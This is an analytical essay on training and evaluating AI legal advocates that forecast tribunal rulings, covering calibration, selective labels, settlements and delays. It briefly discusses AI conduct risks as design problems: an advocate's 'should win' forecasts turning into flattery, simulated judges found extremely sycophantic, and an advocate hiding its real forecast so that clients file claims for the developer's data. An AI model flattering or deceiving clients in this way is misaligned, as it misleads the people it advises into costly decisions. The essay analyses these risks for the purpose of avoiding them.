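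This is reassuring only if the list caught most of the leakage. The language model's classifications matched a law professor's on only 53% of the 30 phrases the professor checked. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", may name the type of claim rather than reveal the outcome. The remaining text is still a summary of facts that a judge selected while explaining a decision. In an earlier experiment, performance dropped when Medvedeva and other colleagues used documents from before the judgment at the European Court of Human Rights. Watson and colleagues point out that those documents may have been missing relevant information, not just leaked answers.

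Search tools can also introduce hindsight. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that even a search limited to older documents can leak later information, because the model that ranks the results has typically been trained on later data. The developer of an AI advocate can avoid much of this problem by saving each client's account, documents and forecast before the ruling. Academic researchers usually can't get such early records.

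### Calibration and deferral

A forecaster that can't predict hard cases reliably might still recognise them and refer them to a person. Saka (2026) tested this in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, using 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Forecasting systems read the facts of each case and predicted whether the court had found a violation. The results may be too favourable because Saka works for JudicialMind, a legal-AI company, and the facts come from final judgments.

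On 200 cases, half with violations and half without, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ranked cases about as well as a simple word-frequency model. All three rated a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen non-violation about 84% of the time. The language models' average calibration errors were 0.16 and 0.21. These figures are a poor guide to performance on the court's real caseload, because 90% of the test cases from that caseload were violations.

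The same difference in base rates caused a larger failure when Saka combined the language models' scores for individual paragraphs using standard formulas for weighing evidence. The calibration error rose to about 0.46, mainly because the formulas used a violation rate of 90% when the sample's rate was 50%. An AI advocate could make the same mistake if its developer trained it on claims that reached a tribunal and then offered it to anyone with a complaint.

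Saka tuned a system, which did not include a language model, to decide a case only when it was confident enough and otherwise refer it to a human. The system decided 14% of the 1,000 cases, with 96.8% accuracy. Answering "violation" every time would have been right for 89.8% of all cases, so the gain is modest. The system was least dependable on cases with no violation. There were too few of these to set a reliable threshold, so its errors for that class exceeded the intended limit in 46% of the random splits of the data.

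Under Saka's rule, a system decides without a human only if its chance of error is no greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the system needs at least 90% confidence to decide alone. The model from Lera and colleagues predicted a win or a loss with that much confidence for about one document in twenty, so it would refer most cases to a human.

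An AI advocate can give a probability instead of naming a winner. If a client with a middling case really has a 40% chance of winning, "40%" is a complete forecast, and the client can already conclude from it that filing is worthwhile. Referring the client to a human is useful when the human could find out more, for example by reading a contract the advocate could not interpret.

### From the ruling to the merits

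Even a perfect forecast of rulings would differ from a case's merit when adjudicators decide on some other basis. The figures in the next few examples are invented.

Adjudicators may vary in how they rule on similar claims. Suppose one manager upholds 70% of a certain type of grievance, another upholds 30%, and the employer assigns them at random. An advocate that isn't told who will decide should forecast 50%, for an average Brier score of 0.25. If it is told the manager's name, it can forecast 70% or 30% and improve its score to 0.21, although the merit of the claims hasn't changed. An advocate rewarded for its forecasts therefore learns the habits of individual managers. This may matter less in court, since Lera and colleagues found that judges' records added little once the model had the case file and the results of similar cases.

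Bias against a group is more serious because it doesn't average out. Suppose adjudicators uphold 60% of a type of claim from native speakers and 20% of identical claims from non-native speakers. A forecaster rewarded on rulings learns to give non-native speakers a 20% chance, which is accurate, and at the earlier stakes those clients should not file. If the advocate presents that figure as an estimate of merit, it also tells them that their claims are weaker than the identical claims of native speakers.

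Hiding the client's background would not solve this, even if nothing in their writing revealed it. With equal numbers in the two groups, the advocate would tell everyone 40%. The second group would then file and lose 0.4 units each on average. These clients need the true win probability to decide what to do. They also need a separate explanation that the low figure reflects how adjudicators treat people like them. That explanation can't be drawn from rulings alone, because biased adjudicators and weaker claims would produce the same rulings.

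Claims can also fail on proof or procedure. In one of Saka's examples, national courts rejected a man's paternity claim as too late without considering why he had delayed or what was best for the child. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation. A forecaster trained on the national rulings would learn that late claims fail, which is useful, but not which late claims ought to succeed. The ruling also wouldn't show whether the client could have fixed the problem. A developer could record the ground for each ruling, so that the advocate learns to distinguish a missed deadline from a missing document or a bad argument.

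Forecasters have few past cases to learn from when a claim is of a new kind. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) describes how claimants compare themselves to people who won earlier cases, while defendants compare the claimants to people who lost. The first person to bring a claim has no earlier winners to cite, so a model that relies on similar cases may base its forecast on failed claims that are only superficially similar. If these clients then give up, there will be no ruling to correct the forecast. A win might also help thousands of later claimants, but the client's own expected value doesn't include that benefit.

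### Holmes and law as prediction

In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law as a prediction of what courts will do. If he was right, the legal merit of a claim is little more than an accurate forecast of how the courts will decide it. This view suits a client like Dana, who mostly wants to know whether she will get her £2,000.

Even on Holmes's definition, a forecast of the manager's ruling would not settle whether Dana is entitled to the bonus, because her manager is not a court. She might have a 10% chance with him and an 80% chance at a tribunal, and only the second figure would describe her legal position. A developer who trains an advocate on workplace rulings therefore can't use Holmes to justify treating those rulings as a measure of merit.

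Unlike a forecaster, a claimant also argues that the adjudicator should read the bonus clause in a particular way, and gives reasons. The adjudicator can't decide whether to accept those reasons by predicting their own ruling. In a new type of case, a good argument may even change the law. The difference between arguing and forecasting matters less where the rule is clear and everyone applies it the same way. Where the rule is unsettled, an advocate can honestly give a client a 5% chance and still write the best argument for changing the law, provided the client understands the odds and wants to go ahead.

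### An appeal to a deferential reviewer

Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to refuse benefits, and 1,000 people appeal to a human reviewer. The system was wrong in 300 of these cases. The reviewer nearly always defers to the system, overturning 6% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the right ones. So 25 appeals succeed, or 2.5%.

| Forecast | If the system was wrong | If the system was right | Average Brier score |
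|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for everyone | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.0244 |
| True win probability | 6% | 1% | 0.0239 |
| True merit | 100% | 0% | 0.289 |

Identifying every wrong decision would improve the advocate's score by only about 0.0005, so training would barely reward learning to do this. If it stated the merits as its forecast, its score would be about twelve times worse. At the earlier stakes, both 6% and 1% are far below the 23% filing threshold. The advocate would advise all 1,000 people not to appeal, and all 300 errors would stand. The agency could then cite the lack of successful appeals as evidence that its system works.

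The low forecast is still accurate, but some clients should appeal anyway. If the benefit is worth £2,000 and the appeal takes £20 worth of time, an appeal with a 6% chance is worth £100 on average after subtracting the time. An appeal may also open the way to a tribunal that examines the case afresh. If that tribunal would overturn 70% of the wrong decisions that reached it, a client willing to continue would have about a 72% chance over both stages. An advocate that forecasts only the reviewer's decision would leave out the chance of winning at the tribunal.

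Public employment offices in Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into profiles, and staff accepted the automatic profile in 99.4% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the computer effectively made the final decision in many areas but was only part of the assessment in others. Staff also sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person. The high rate of agreement doesn't prove that staff deferred to the algorithm, since people also agree with a system that is usually right.

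Experiments with known errors are more informative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Reviewers face a similar extra effort when they have to write reasons for overturning a decision but not for confirming it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

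Other studies found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy in 3.9%. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial that gave child-protection workers an algorithm's predictions. The workers did not follow them mechanically, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) found that oversight in the Polish system depended on policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, so a reviewer in one agency may behave quite differently from one in another.

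None of these studies tested a reviewer hearing an appeal. An appellant's letter might reduce deference by giving the reviewer a reason to look again, but the hypothetical reviewer is still plausible. An agency could test for deference by adding some decisions it knows to be wrong to a reviewer's normal workload and counting how many the reviewer overturns.

### Other labels for merit

A label is the result a developer scores a forecast against. If a ruling is a poor label for merit, the developer could use another label.

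A developer could use the rulings of a higher body as labels, such as a tribunal that hears appeals from employers' decisions. A higher body can correct a biased manager or a deferential reviewer, as the European Court of Human Rights did for the father whose national courts had refused to hear him. But few cases get that far, and those that do are unusual, so the 90% violation rate in Saka's data doesn't mean that nine in ten people with a human-rights complaint are right. Higher bodies may also share the bias of the ones below, or defer to them on the facts. To check the labels, the developer could pay for further appeals in a random sample of the claims that clients lost, and see whether forecasts trained on the usual appeals are also accurate for these.

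Another option is to ask a panel of independent experts, who haven't seen the ruling, to vote on whether the claim ought to succeed. If three of five say yes, the label is 0.6. This would work for claims that no higher body hears, including first claims of their kind. The experts need to read the whole file, including the evidence, because a summary may omit what matters. They may also disagree or share a prejudice. On a different task, the professor and the PhD candidate who checked phrases for Watson and colleagues agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

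A developer could check the panel by giving the same files to a second panel and comparing the votes. It could also take some files where it knows the truth, remove a piece of evidence from each, and give them to both panels. If most experts reject Dana's claim without the text message but accept it with the message, their votes measure what she can prove and are no better than a ruling at showing what she deserves.

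The advocate could instead give two forecasts, "should win" and "will win". Before Dana finds the message, the advocate might tell her that she should win if her account is right, but has a 40% chance of winning. That gap would be a reason for her to look for proof, and a similar gap would be a reason for the benefit claimants to take their case past the reviewer. The developer would score "will win" against the ruling, and "should win" against the votes of a panel or the rulings of a higher body.

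Without an independent label, "should win" forecasts could become flattery. An advocate could tell every client that they deserve to win and that the adjudicator will wrongly reject them. Clients might like that answer very much, and a loss would seem to confirm it. The developer can test the forecasts on claims that lose at the first stage, because those with higher "should win" forecasts ought to succeed more often on further appeal. If they don't, and panels see no more merit in them either, clients learn nothing about their claims from the forecast.

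## Cases whose ruling comes late or never

Scoring a forecast requires a ruling, and most grievances never get one. British employment disputes give a rough idea of where they drop out. Before claiming at an employment tribunal, a worker must usually notify Acas, which tries to help the two sides settle. Acas' *Statistical bulletin* reports that 68% of notifications in the last quarter of 2025 did not lead to a tribunal claim, and that 80% of tribunal cases in early 2026 did not go to a hearing. In its 2025–26 annual report, Acas says it resolved 36% of notifications. According to Peninsula's *Latest Acas employment tribunal data reveals rise in disability discrimination*, about 71% of the tribunal cases that ended without a hearing in early 2025 settled through Acas, and claimants withdrew the rest.

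The table applies these shares to 100 people who ask an AI advocate about a dispute at work. Nobody counts how many such people take no further step, so the table's figure of half is an assumption.

| What happens | People |
|---|---|
| They never notify Acas (assumed) | 50 |
| Acas resolves the dispute before a claim | 18 |
| They notify Acas, then abandon the dispute | 16 |
| They claim at a tribunal, then settle | 9 |
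| They claim at a tribunal, then withdraw | 4 |
| They get a hearing | 3 |

Only three of the 100 forecasts can ever be checked against a ruling. The table is approximate because its shares come from different periods. But if Acas counts from the notification, its annual figure of 7% for cases that end in a hearing is close to the table's 3 in 50. A developer who collected results a year after the advice would have fewer rulings, because many of the 16 tribunal claims would still be pending.

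Cases can also end for reasons unrelated to merit. According to the official *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), judges decided only 45% of the immigration appeals that ended between April and June. Appellants withdrew 29%, the tribunal struck out 17% because nobody had paid the fee, and the other 9% were invalid or late.

### Selective labels

Labels are selective when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, which uses bail as its example. The court can find out whether a defendant would come back only if the judge releases them. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the same example, citing a 2018 study by Kleinberg and others. Medical researchers have long known a similar problem as verification bias. *Target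 Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong when only some patients get the definitive test to confirm the diagnosis.

In the bail example, a judge decides which outcomes become visible, and a researcher uses those outcomes to test an algorithm. An AI advocate itself affects which outcomes become visible, because clients act on its forecasts.

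### Self-confirming pessimism

Suppose 100 of the 300 middling clients have an unfamiliar kind of claim. Each has a true 40% chance of winning, but the advocate puts it at 5%. None of them files, so together they miss out on about 40 wins and 220 units of net value, and there are no rulings to count against the forecast.

The advocate's measured accuracy improves. If all the strong and middling clients filed and got honest forecasts, the average Brier score on their claims would be 0.208. Without the 100 unfamiliar claims it is 0.200, because uncertain claims like those score badly. If the 100 clients had filed despite the forecast of 5%, their average score would have been about 0.36, and the developer would have noticed.

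The opposite error, excessive optimism, produces the rulings needed to correct it. If the advocate rates 100 weak claims at 40%, the clients file and about 95 of them lose. That costs them 235 units, but it also gives the developer 100 rulings that together show the forecast was too high. Because rulings correct only this error, an advocate that starts out making both errors equally often will become more pessimistic as it trains.

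Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, describes the same difficulty for any system that accepts or rejects people and gets results only for those it accepts. The most common approach is to update the model on the accepted cases alone, which Wei notes may produce a worse policy than was achievable.

A few stubborn clients could break the cycle. If ten of the 100 filed against advice, about four would win. If the 5% forecast were correct, four or more of the ten would win only about once in a thousand times. But clients who ignore the advice may have better evidence than the rest, so their wins wouldn't show that the other 90 should also have filed.

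### Calibration among those who file

Missing rulings can also hide excessive optimism. Suppose a developer builds an advocate from the records of a human adviser who encouraged only clients with strong or middling cases. Those 500 clients won 280 cases, or 56%. An advocate that tells every client they have a 56% chance of winning therefore looks perfectly calibrated on those records.

The developer then offers the advocate to all 1,000 clients. The advocate tells the 500 weak clients that they have a 56% chance of winning, when their actual chance is 5%. Everyone files, and the advocate's forecasts imply 560 wins, but only 305 clients win. The weak group loses 1,175 units, as it would with a flattering advocate, although this one was never rewarded for pleasing anyone.

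Calibration checks therefore have to cover the people who will use the advocate. Rulings can't supply that check for people who never file.

### Which disputes go to trial

Even among filed claims, those that adjudicators decide differ from those that settle. The best-known theory of why comes from George Priest and Benjamin Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) reviews the theory and the evidence on it.

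Priest and Klein place every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard, which is itself a point on the line. Claimants win every case to the right of that point and lose the rest. Neither side knows exactly where its case lies, so each estimates the position with a random error and works out a probability that the claimant will win.

The case goes to trial if the claimant's minimum settlement is more than the defendant will pay. Let *P*c and *P*d be the claimant's and the defendant's estimates of the claimant's chance of winning, and *J* the sum at stake. If *C* is the two sides' total cost of a trial and *S* their total cost of settling, there is a trial when:

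*P*c − *P*d > (*C* − *S*)/*J*

Suppose Dana takes her £2,000 claim to a tribunal, and a hearing would cost each side £300 more than settling. The right-hand side is then 600/2,000, or 30%. If Dana thinks her case lies exactly on the standard, she gives herself a 50% chance of winning and won't accept less than £1,000 − £300 = £700. If her employer places the case one standard error further left, it gives her a 16% chance and will pay at most £320 + £300 = £620. They can't agree, so the case goes to a hearing.

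Now suppose both move their estimates two standard errors to the left. They still disagree by the same distance on the line, but Dana now puts her chance at about 2% and her employer puts it at about 0.1%. Her employer would pay up to £302 to avoid the hearing, and Dana would take much less or drop the claim. Clear cases therefore tend to settle, while those close to the standard tend to go to trial.

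As both sides' estimates become more accurate, the only cases left to dispute are those very close to the standard. About half of these lie on each side of it, so Priest and Klein predict that claimants will win about 50% of trials, whatever the law is and however strong most claims are. The prediction applies only if both sides have the same amount at stake.

### The 50% prediction after forty years

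Klerman and Lee distinguish two readings of the prediction. The first is that the win rate at trial approaches 50% as the parties' forecasts become perfect. The second is that this rate is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial. Both are hard to test. If forecasts were perfect, there would be no trials to observe, and testing the second reading requires knowing how settled cases would have ended.

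They proved in earlier work that the first reading follows from Priest and Klein's assumptions, but the second holds only for some mixes of disputes. Models in which one side knows more than the other predict different results. In some, the better-informed side wins more often, and the economist Steven Shavell showed that any win rate is possible.

The evidence for 50% is also weak. A study by Joel Waldfogel found win rates close to 50% where few cases went to trial and far from 50% where many did, which supports the first reading. But nearly all studies that look for a 50% win rate fail to find one. Priest and Klein inferred that about 99% of American cases settled because only 1% went to trial. Judges end many cases without a trial, however, and later research puts the American settlement rate at around two-thirds. In other countries it is often 20% or lower. Real disputes are therefore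 far from the conditions in which the prediction should hold.

The simpler claim that tried cases are not a random sample has survived. The most direct evidence comes from a study in which experts reviewed medical malpractice files, including those of settled claims. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for the rest. With 100 claims of each kind, there would be 33 trials, only 10 of them involving an error. A forecaster trained on those trials alone could easily learn to treat most malpractice claims as unfounded, even though half of the original 200 were sound. The size of the effect varies, however. In New York City contingency-fee cases, Klerman, Lee and Eric Helland found that settlements had almost the same average and spread as the expected value of trial awards, which suggests little or no selection.

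Klerman and Lee conclude that Priest and Klein were largely wrong to believe that win rates at trial reveal nothing about the law or the quality of claims. Claimants in employment discrimination cases, for example, won less often at trial during recessions, when people who can't find new work probably bring weaker claims. An AI advocate's developer can therefore learn something from a falling win rate, but can't use it to measure the strength of all the clients' cases.

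In the model, if better forecasts reach both sides, the gap between *P*c and *P*d shrinks and more cases settle. The developer then has fewer rulings to check the forecasts against when rewarding them.

### Scoring a settlement

A settlement is neither a win nor a loss, because no adjudicator has decided the claim. Suppose 60% of middling claims settle and 40% of the rest win. The apparent success rate is 76% if the developer counts settlements as wins, but only 16% if it counts them as losses. An advocate trained on the 76% figure would tell these clients to refuse reasonable offers. One trained on the 16% figure would tell them not to file, since 16% is below the 23% threshold.

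Dropping settlements from the data would give the right answer in this example only because the settled claims are as strong as the others. The malpractice study shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

If a developer scores a settlement as a partial win, so that £700 on a £2,000 claim counts as 0.35, the score reflects what each side would give up to avoid a hearing as well as the chance of winning. If Dana and her employer both think she has a 40% chance, any sum between £500 and £1,100, or 25% to 55% of the claim, leaves both better off than a hearing would. If they both put her chance at 5%, the employer should still pay up to £400, or 20%, to avoid the hearing. An advocate trained on such payments would learn to overrate weak claims. In HRreview's *AI claims clog Employment Tribunal as HR faces cost, delays and risk*, the solicitor Ella Bond expects AI to bring more speculative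 claims, which would leave employers weighing the cost of a defence against an early settlement.

Giving settlement its own category is better. The advocate could tell a client with a middling case that there is a 60% chance of a settlement, a 16% chance of a win and a 24% chance of a loss. A three-way Brier score, which is still a proper scoring rule, adds the squared errors for all three, so a settlement would give a score of 0.4² + 0.16² + 0.24², or about 0.24. The advocate would also state the chance of winning if the case goes to a ruling, here 40%, and the developer would score that figure only on cases that do.

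To decide whether to file, the client also needs to know how much money to expect. The developer can score a forecast of the amount by its squared error, which is lowest on average when the advocate states the true mean. This works for both settlements and awards, provided clients report what they received. The developer should keep this forecast separate from the merit forecast, because a client with a sound claim may settle for little if they can't afford to wait.

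Withdrawals also need care, because claimants may withdraw after a settlement. According to the *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, Glasgow City Council settled a bulk case of equal-pay claims between November 2023 and March 2024, and the claimants then withdrew them. A developer who treated every withdrawal as a defeat would count all these claimants as having lost.

### How long rulings take

Waiting times in British tribunals are long and rising. Social security appeals that ended between April and June 2026 took an average of 37 weeks, three weeks longer than a year earlier. Immigration appeals took an average of 65 weeks, 13 weeks longer than a year earlier. Legal Futures' *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall* reports that the insurer ARAG calculated an average of 59.6 weeks for employment tribunals from official data for April 2026.

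These averages cover only closed cases, so they may understate the wait for people filing now. Employment tribunals received 14,000 single claims between April and June and closed 6,100, which left 70,000 open. At that rate, closing the open claims would take nearly three years even if nobody filed another. Mondaq reports that a tribunal in South London will probably hear a new five-day case in 2029.

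A ruling that arrives late may reflect conditions that no longer exist. Suppose a manager who upheld 40% of a certain type of grievance leaves, and the successor upholds 15%. If rulings take a year, the advocate keeps telling clients they have a 40% chance for at least that long. Each client who files on that advice loses about 1 unit on average.

Rules also change. The main parts of the Renters' Rights Act, which gives tenants in England new rights, took effect on 1 May 2026, and the official figures will not cover a full quarter under the Act until December. An advocate trained on older rulings could have learned rules that no longer apply to a tenant's dispute. Retraining it on the newest rulings may not help at first, because many of them will concern events before the change. The developer can reduce the problem by recording who made each ruling and which version of the rules applied.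 The advocate can then read the new rule and use old rulings only for questions that the change did not affect, such as what counts as proof of a date.

### Quick cases arrive first

Early rulings come disproportionately from quick cases, and Lera and colleagues found that the longest cases were harder to predict from the start. Suppose adjudicators decide all the strong and weak claims within a year but take two years to decide the middling ones. An honest advocate's average Brier score is 0.080 after the first year and 0.128 once all the rulings are in. A developer who saw only the first score would think the advocate forecasts much better than it does.

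Cases that end quickly can also have different results from those that take longer. Imagine 100 people file on the same day and 40 will eventually win. The tribunal strikes out 25 of the losing claims within six months and decides nothing else that year. After one year, the win rate among decided cases is zero, and an advocate trained on it would discourage everyone with a similar claim.

One remedy is to wait until nearly every claim filed in a given month has ended, but this makes the information even older. Another is to forecast events with a deadline. The advocate could state the chances of each outcome within 12 months: the client wins, loses, settles or is still waiting. After 12 months, the developer can score the forecast for everybody who filed, because "still waiting" is one of the outcomes. Clients would find this useful too, since someone who needs £2,000 for next month's rent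 may prefer a small settlement now to a probable win in 2029.

### Forecasting closed cases from dated records

Developers can avoid the wait by backtesting: forecasting the rulings in old cases using only the documents that existed at the time, then comparing the forecasts with the actual rulings. This takes little work if dated records exist, and developers can repeat it for every new version of the advocate. Like any study of past cases, it needs protection against leaked results.

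Backtesting avoids the wait for outcomes, but past decisions still determine which cases have outcomes to test against. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from his own work for a small-loans company. The repayment record showed who was right when a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, but there was no such record when the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved.

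Old cases can similarly show that a new advocate is too pessimistic about claims an earlier adviser encouraged. If the 100 people with unfamiliar claims had filed on that adviser's advice, the records would contain about 40 wins, and a forecast of 5% would look far too low. If the earlier adviser had also turned them away, the backtest would not reveal the error.

### Interim rulings

Some procedures produce an early decision that could serve as a label. For instance, before a full judicial review of an immigration decision, a judge decides whether the case may proceed. Between April and June 2026, judges let 14% of about 1,200 applications proceed, plus 64 after an oral hearing. Only 34 cases received a decision at a full hearing that quarter, and claimants won 47% of them.

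An interim ruling comes sooner, but permission to proceed means only that the case deserves a full hearing. More than half of those who got a full hearing in that quarter still lost, so an advocate rewarded for predicting permission as if it were victory would be far too optimistic about the cases that got permission. It should forecast each stage separately. If a client has a 14% chance of permission and a 47% chance of winning after that, the chance of winning a case pursued to the end is 0.14 × 0.47, or about 7%. The developer can score the first forecast early and the second later, but can score neither if the client never files.

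### Reweighting by the chance of being observed

If some kinds of client are less likely to file, a developer can give more weight to the rulings of those who do. Each ruling's weight is 1 divided by that client's probability of filing. In the table below, all the strong clients file, as do half of the middling ones and a tenth of the weak ones.

| Group | Clients | Filed | Expected wins | Weight | Weighted wins |
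|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 200 | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Middling | 300 | 150 | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Weak | 500 | 50 | 2.5 | 10 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 222.5 | | 305 |

The raw win rate is 56%. The weighted rate is 30.5% (305 out of 1,000), which is correct for the whole group. The calculation takes almost no work, but it depends on two assumptions that can easily be false for grievances.

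First, every type of client must have some chance of filing. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because people make some decisions so consistently that certain cases never appear in the data. For example, none of the 100 clients with unfamiliar claims files, so there is no ruling to weight.

Second, the developer must know everything that affects both whether a client files and whether they win. Suppose the 50 weak clients who file are the ones with a helpful text message, and 15 of them win. Weighting would count these as 150 wins among 500 clients, or 30%, and the advocate would tell the whole group to file. But if the other 450 filed, they might win only 10 cases in total. *Robust Design and Evaluation* warns that ignoring such hidden factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.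 An advocate is more likely than most systems to record them, because it can ask clients what evidence they have and, if they don't file, why.

### Bounds on the missing results

Without those assumptions, a developer can still calculate the best and worst possible results. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calculates these bounds for cases where the decision-maker saw information that the algorithm did not. It gives exact estimates only when it assumes that the recorded facts explain which results are missing and that every type of case has some chance of being observed.

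If 500 of 1,000 clients file claims and 280 of them win, the win rate for all 1,000 must lie between 28% and 78%. The lower figure assumes that every unfiled claim would have lost, and the upper figure assumes that all of them would have won. The true rate of 30.5% lies within this range, but the range is too wide to guide a decision. For the 100 unfamiliar claims, the bounds run from 0% to 100%. Bounds this wide show how little the developer knows, which may be reason enough to pay for better evidence.

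Comparing two versions of an advocate is easier. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that a trial randomly assigning cases to human decision-makers with or without AI assistance can measure the difference in how well the two groups classify cases, even though some results are missing in both. Suppose 1,000 clients get an encouraging adviser and 1,000 similar clients get a cautious one. All of the first group file and 305 win. In the second group, 500 file and 280 win. The encouraging adviser produced 500 more claims but only 25 more wins, so about 5% of the extra claims succeeded, and they weren't worth filing.

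Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, also uses differences between decision-makers. It starts with the cases accepted by the most lenient decision-maker, whose results are known, and lets the algorithm reject some of them until it is as strict as another decision-maker. A developer could let the AI advocate choose which 500 of the encouraging adviser's 1,000 clients should file, then count how many of those had won. If a stricter human adviser's 500 filed claims included 250 wins and the advocate's 500 included 280, the advocate would be better at picking claims.

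Both comparisons assume that the result depends only on whether a client files. D'Amour notes that one client's result must also not depend on what others do. This assumption may fail if an advocate sends thousands of extra claims to one tribunal, because judges with longer queues may rule differently. If even the most lenient adviser turns away unfamiliar claims, contraction can't recover the results of those claims.

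### Simulated rulings

A language model could act as the adjudicator and rule on every claim within minutes, including claims that nobody files. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots improved when simulated customers saw the simulated consequences of a purchase. That simulation could use the true product details, whereas a simulated adjudicator would have to decide the question in dispute.

Research at Princeton suggests that such an adjudicator might be too agreeable. In *Facts & Fictions*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues tested AI systems that simulate US Supreme Court justices so that lawyers can practise oral argument. Each system predicts what a particular justice would say next, given the facts, the legal question and the argument so far. Law students and other evaluators found the simulated questions very realistic, and most models broadly covered more than 60% of the issues the real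 justices raised. The best model covered at most 41% of the finer details of those issues.

Even the best simulators objected less than 40% of the time when the researchers had the lawyer deliberately break courtroom etiquette. They detected the lawyer switching to the opponent's side halfway through less than 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call the simulators extremely sycophantic and point out that training on human preferences tends to discourage disagreement.

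The tests covered questions, not rulings, so a simulated adjudicator might do better. But one that misses a change of sides may also miss a letter that gives Dana's resignation date as 2 July on one page and 28 June on the next. An advocate trained on its rulings would learn that inconsistent letters succeed. Flattery could then return even without client ratings. Asking people whether the rulings look realistic wouldn't reveal the problem, because evaluators found even the sycophantic simulators' questions realistic.

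A simulated adjudicator may also share the advocate's blind spots. If the same underlying model rates the 100 unfamiliar claims at 5% as an adviser, it will probably reject most of them as a judge. A developer can test a simulator on dated records of closed cases and on letters with planted contradictions. A simulator that passes would be useful for finding gaps in a draft, but it could still be wrong about kinds of claims that no adjudicator has decided.

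### Reviewing a random sample

For clients who never file, the most promising remedy is to have an independent adviser review a random sample of the cases the AI advocate discouraged. The adviser sees the whole case file but not the advocate's forecast, which could influence the review. If the adviser thinks the claim is worth pursuing, the client is told and gets help filing it.

Suppose the advocate discourages the 500 clients with weak cases and the 100 with unfamiliar claims. A random tenth of them would include about 50 with weak cases and 10 with unfamiliar claims. If the adviser recognises that those 10 have a reasonable chance and they file, about four will win. Three or more wins would be strong evidence against the 5% forecast, because that would happen about 1% of the time if the forecast was right and about 83% of the time if the true chance was 40%.

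The developer chooses a tenth of the discouraged clients at random, so each reviewed client represents ten. Every discouraged client also has a known chance of review, which makes it possible to reweight the adviser's assessments. The developer could also sample unevenly, reviewing half of the clients whose claims look unlike anything in the training data and one in fifty of those who are simply out of time, as long as the weights reflect those rates.

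If each review takes half a unit of an adviser's time, 60 reviews use 30 units, more than the roughly 22 gained by the 10 clients who file. The programme is still worthwhile if it corrects the advocate, because the next 100 people with the same kind of claim would gain 220. Its main weakness is that the adviser may share the advocate's mistake. If both reject an unfamiliar claim, it still never gets a ruling, so the developer should sometimes send the same file to a second adviser with different experience. The reviews are available in days, but confirming them with rulings takes as long as any other case.

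Telling a random tenth of the 500 weak clients to file would be a simpler way to collect the missing rulings, and would give the developer 50 rulings from people who otherwise never appear in the data. But about 47 or 48 of those clients would lose, and together they would be 117.5 units worse off. Some could face a costs order like the one against Khan. To get them to file, the advocate would have to hide its real forecast from people who came to it for advice, and most of the benefit would go to later clients.

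Doubt about the forecast alone rarely justifies this. Suppose a claim's true chance of success is either 5% or 40%. Filing is in the client's interest only if the probability that 40% is the true figure is more than about 52%. Below that, the client would be paying for information that mainly helps the developer.

Random review avoids the problem because chance decides only who gets a second opinion. Every client still receives advice that the advocate or the independent adviser believes is right, and nobody files a claim that both consider hopeless. A developer who needs a ruling on such a claim could ask for a volunteer, warn them that the case will probably fail, and cover any losses they suffer. The employer would still have to answer the claim, and other people would wait longer for their hearings.

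## Separating the merit assessment from the drafting

A developer could split an AI advocate into two components, an assessor that forecasts the ruling and a drafter that writes the letter, and train each with its own reward. The case for this rests on three claims: that arguing one side distorts a forecast, that a forecaster that also writes the letter can make its forecast come true, and that a single reward lets gains in client approval offset losses in accuracy.

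### Whether taking a side distorts judgement

The evidence that roles distort judgement comes mainly from experiments with people. In one series, pairs of students read the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Both guessed what a judge had awarded based on the same pages, and could earn a reward for a close guess. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that the plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants'. In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993) found that pairs with a larger bias were less likely to settle.

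That correlation could mean that bias prevented settlements or that stubborn people were more biased. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) tested this by varying when people learned their roles. Some learned them before reading the file, while others read the file and made their guesses first, then learned their roles just before negotiating. When the roles came first, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they came afterwards. Autor (2006) explains in his lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate once you have made it. Because the second group's guesses could not favour a side they had not yet been given, the evidence that bias prevents settlement is that they still settled more often after learning their roles.

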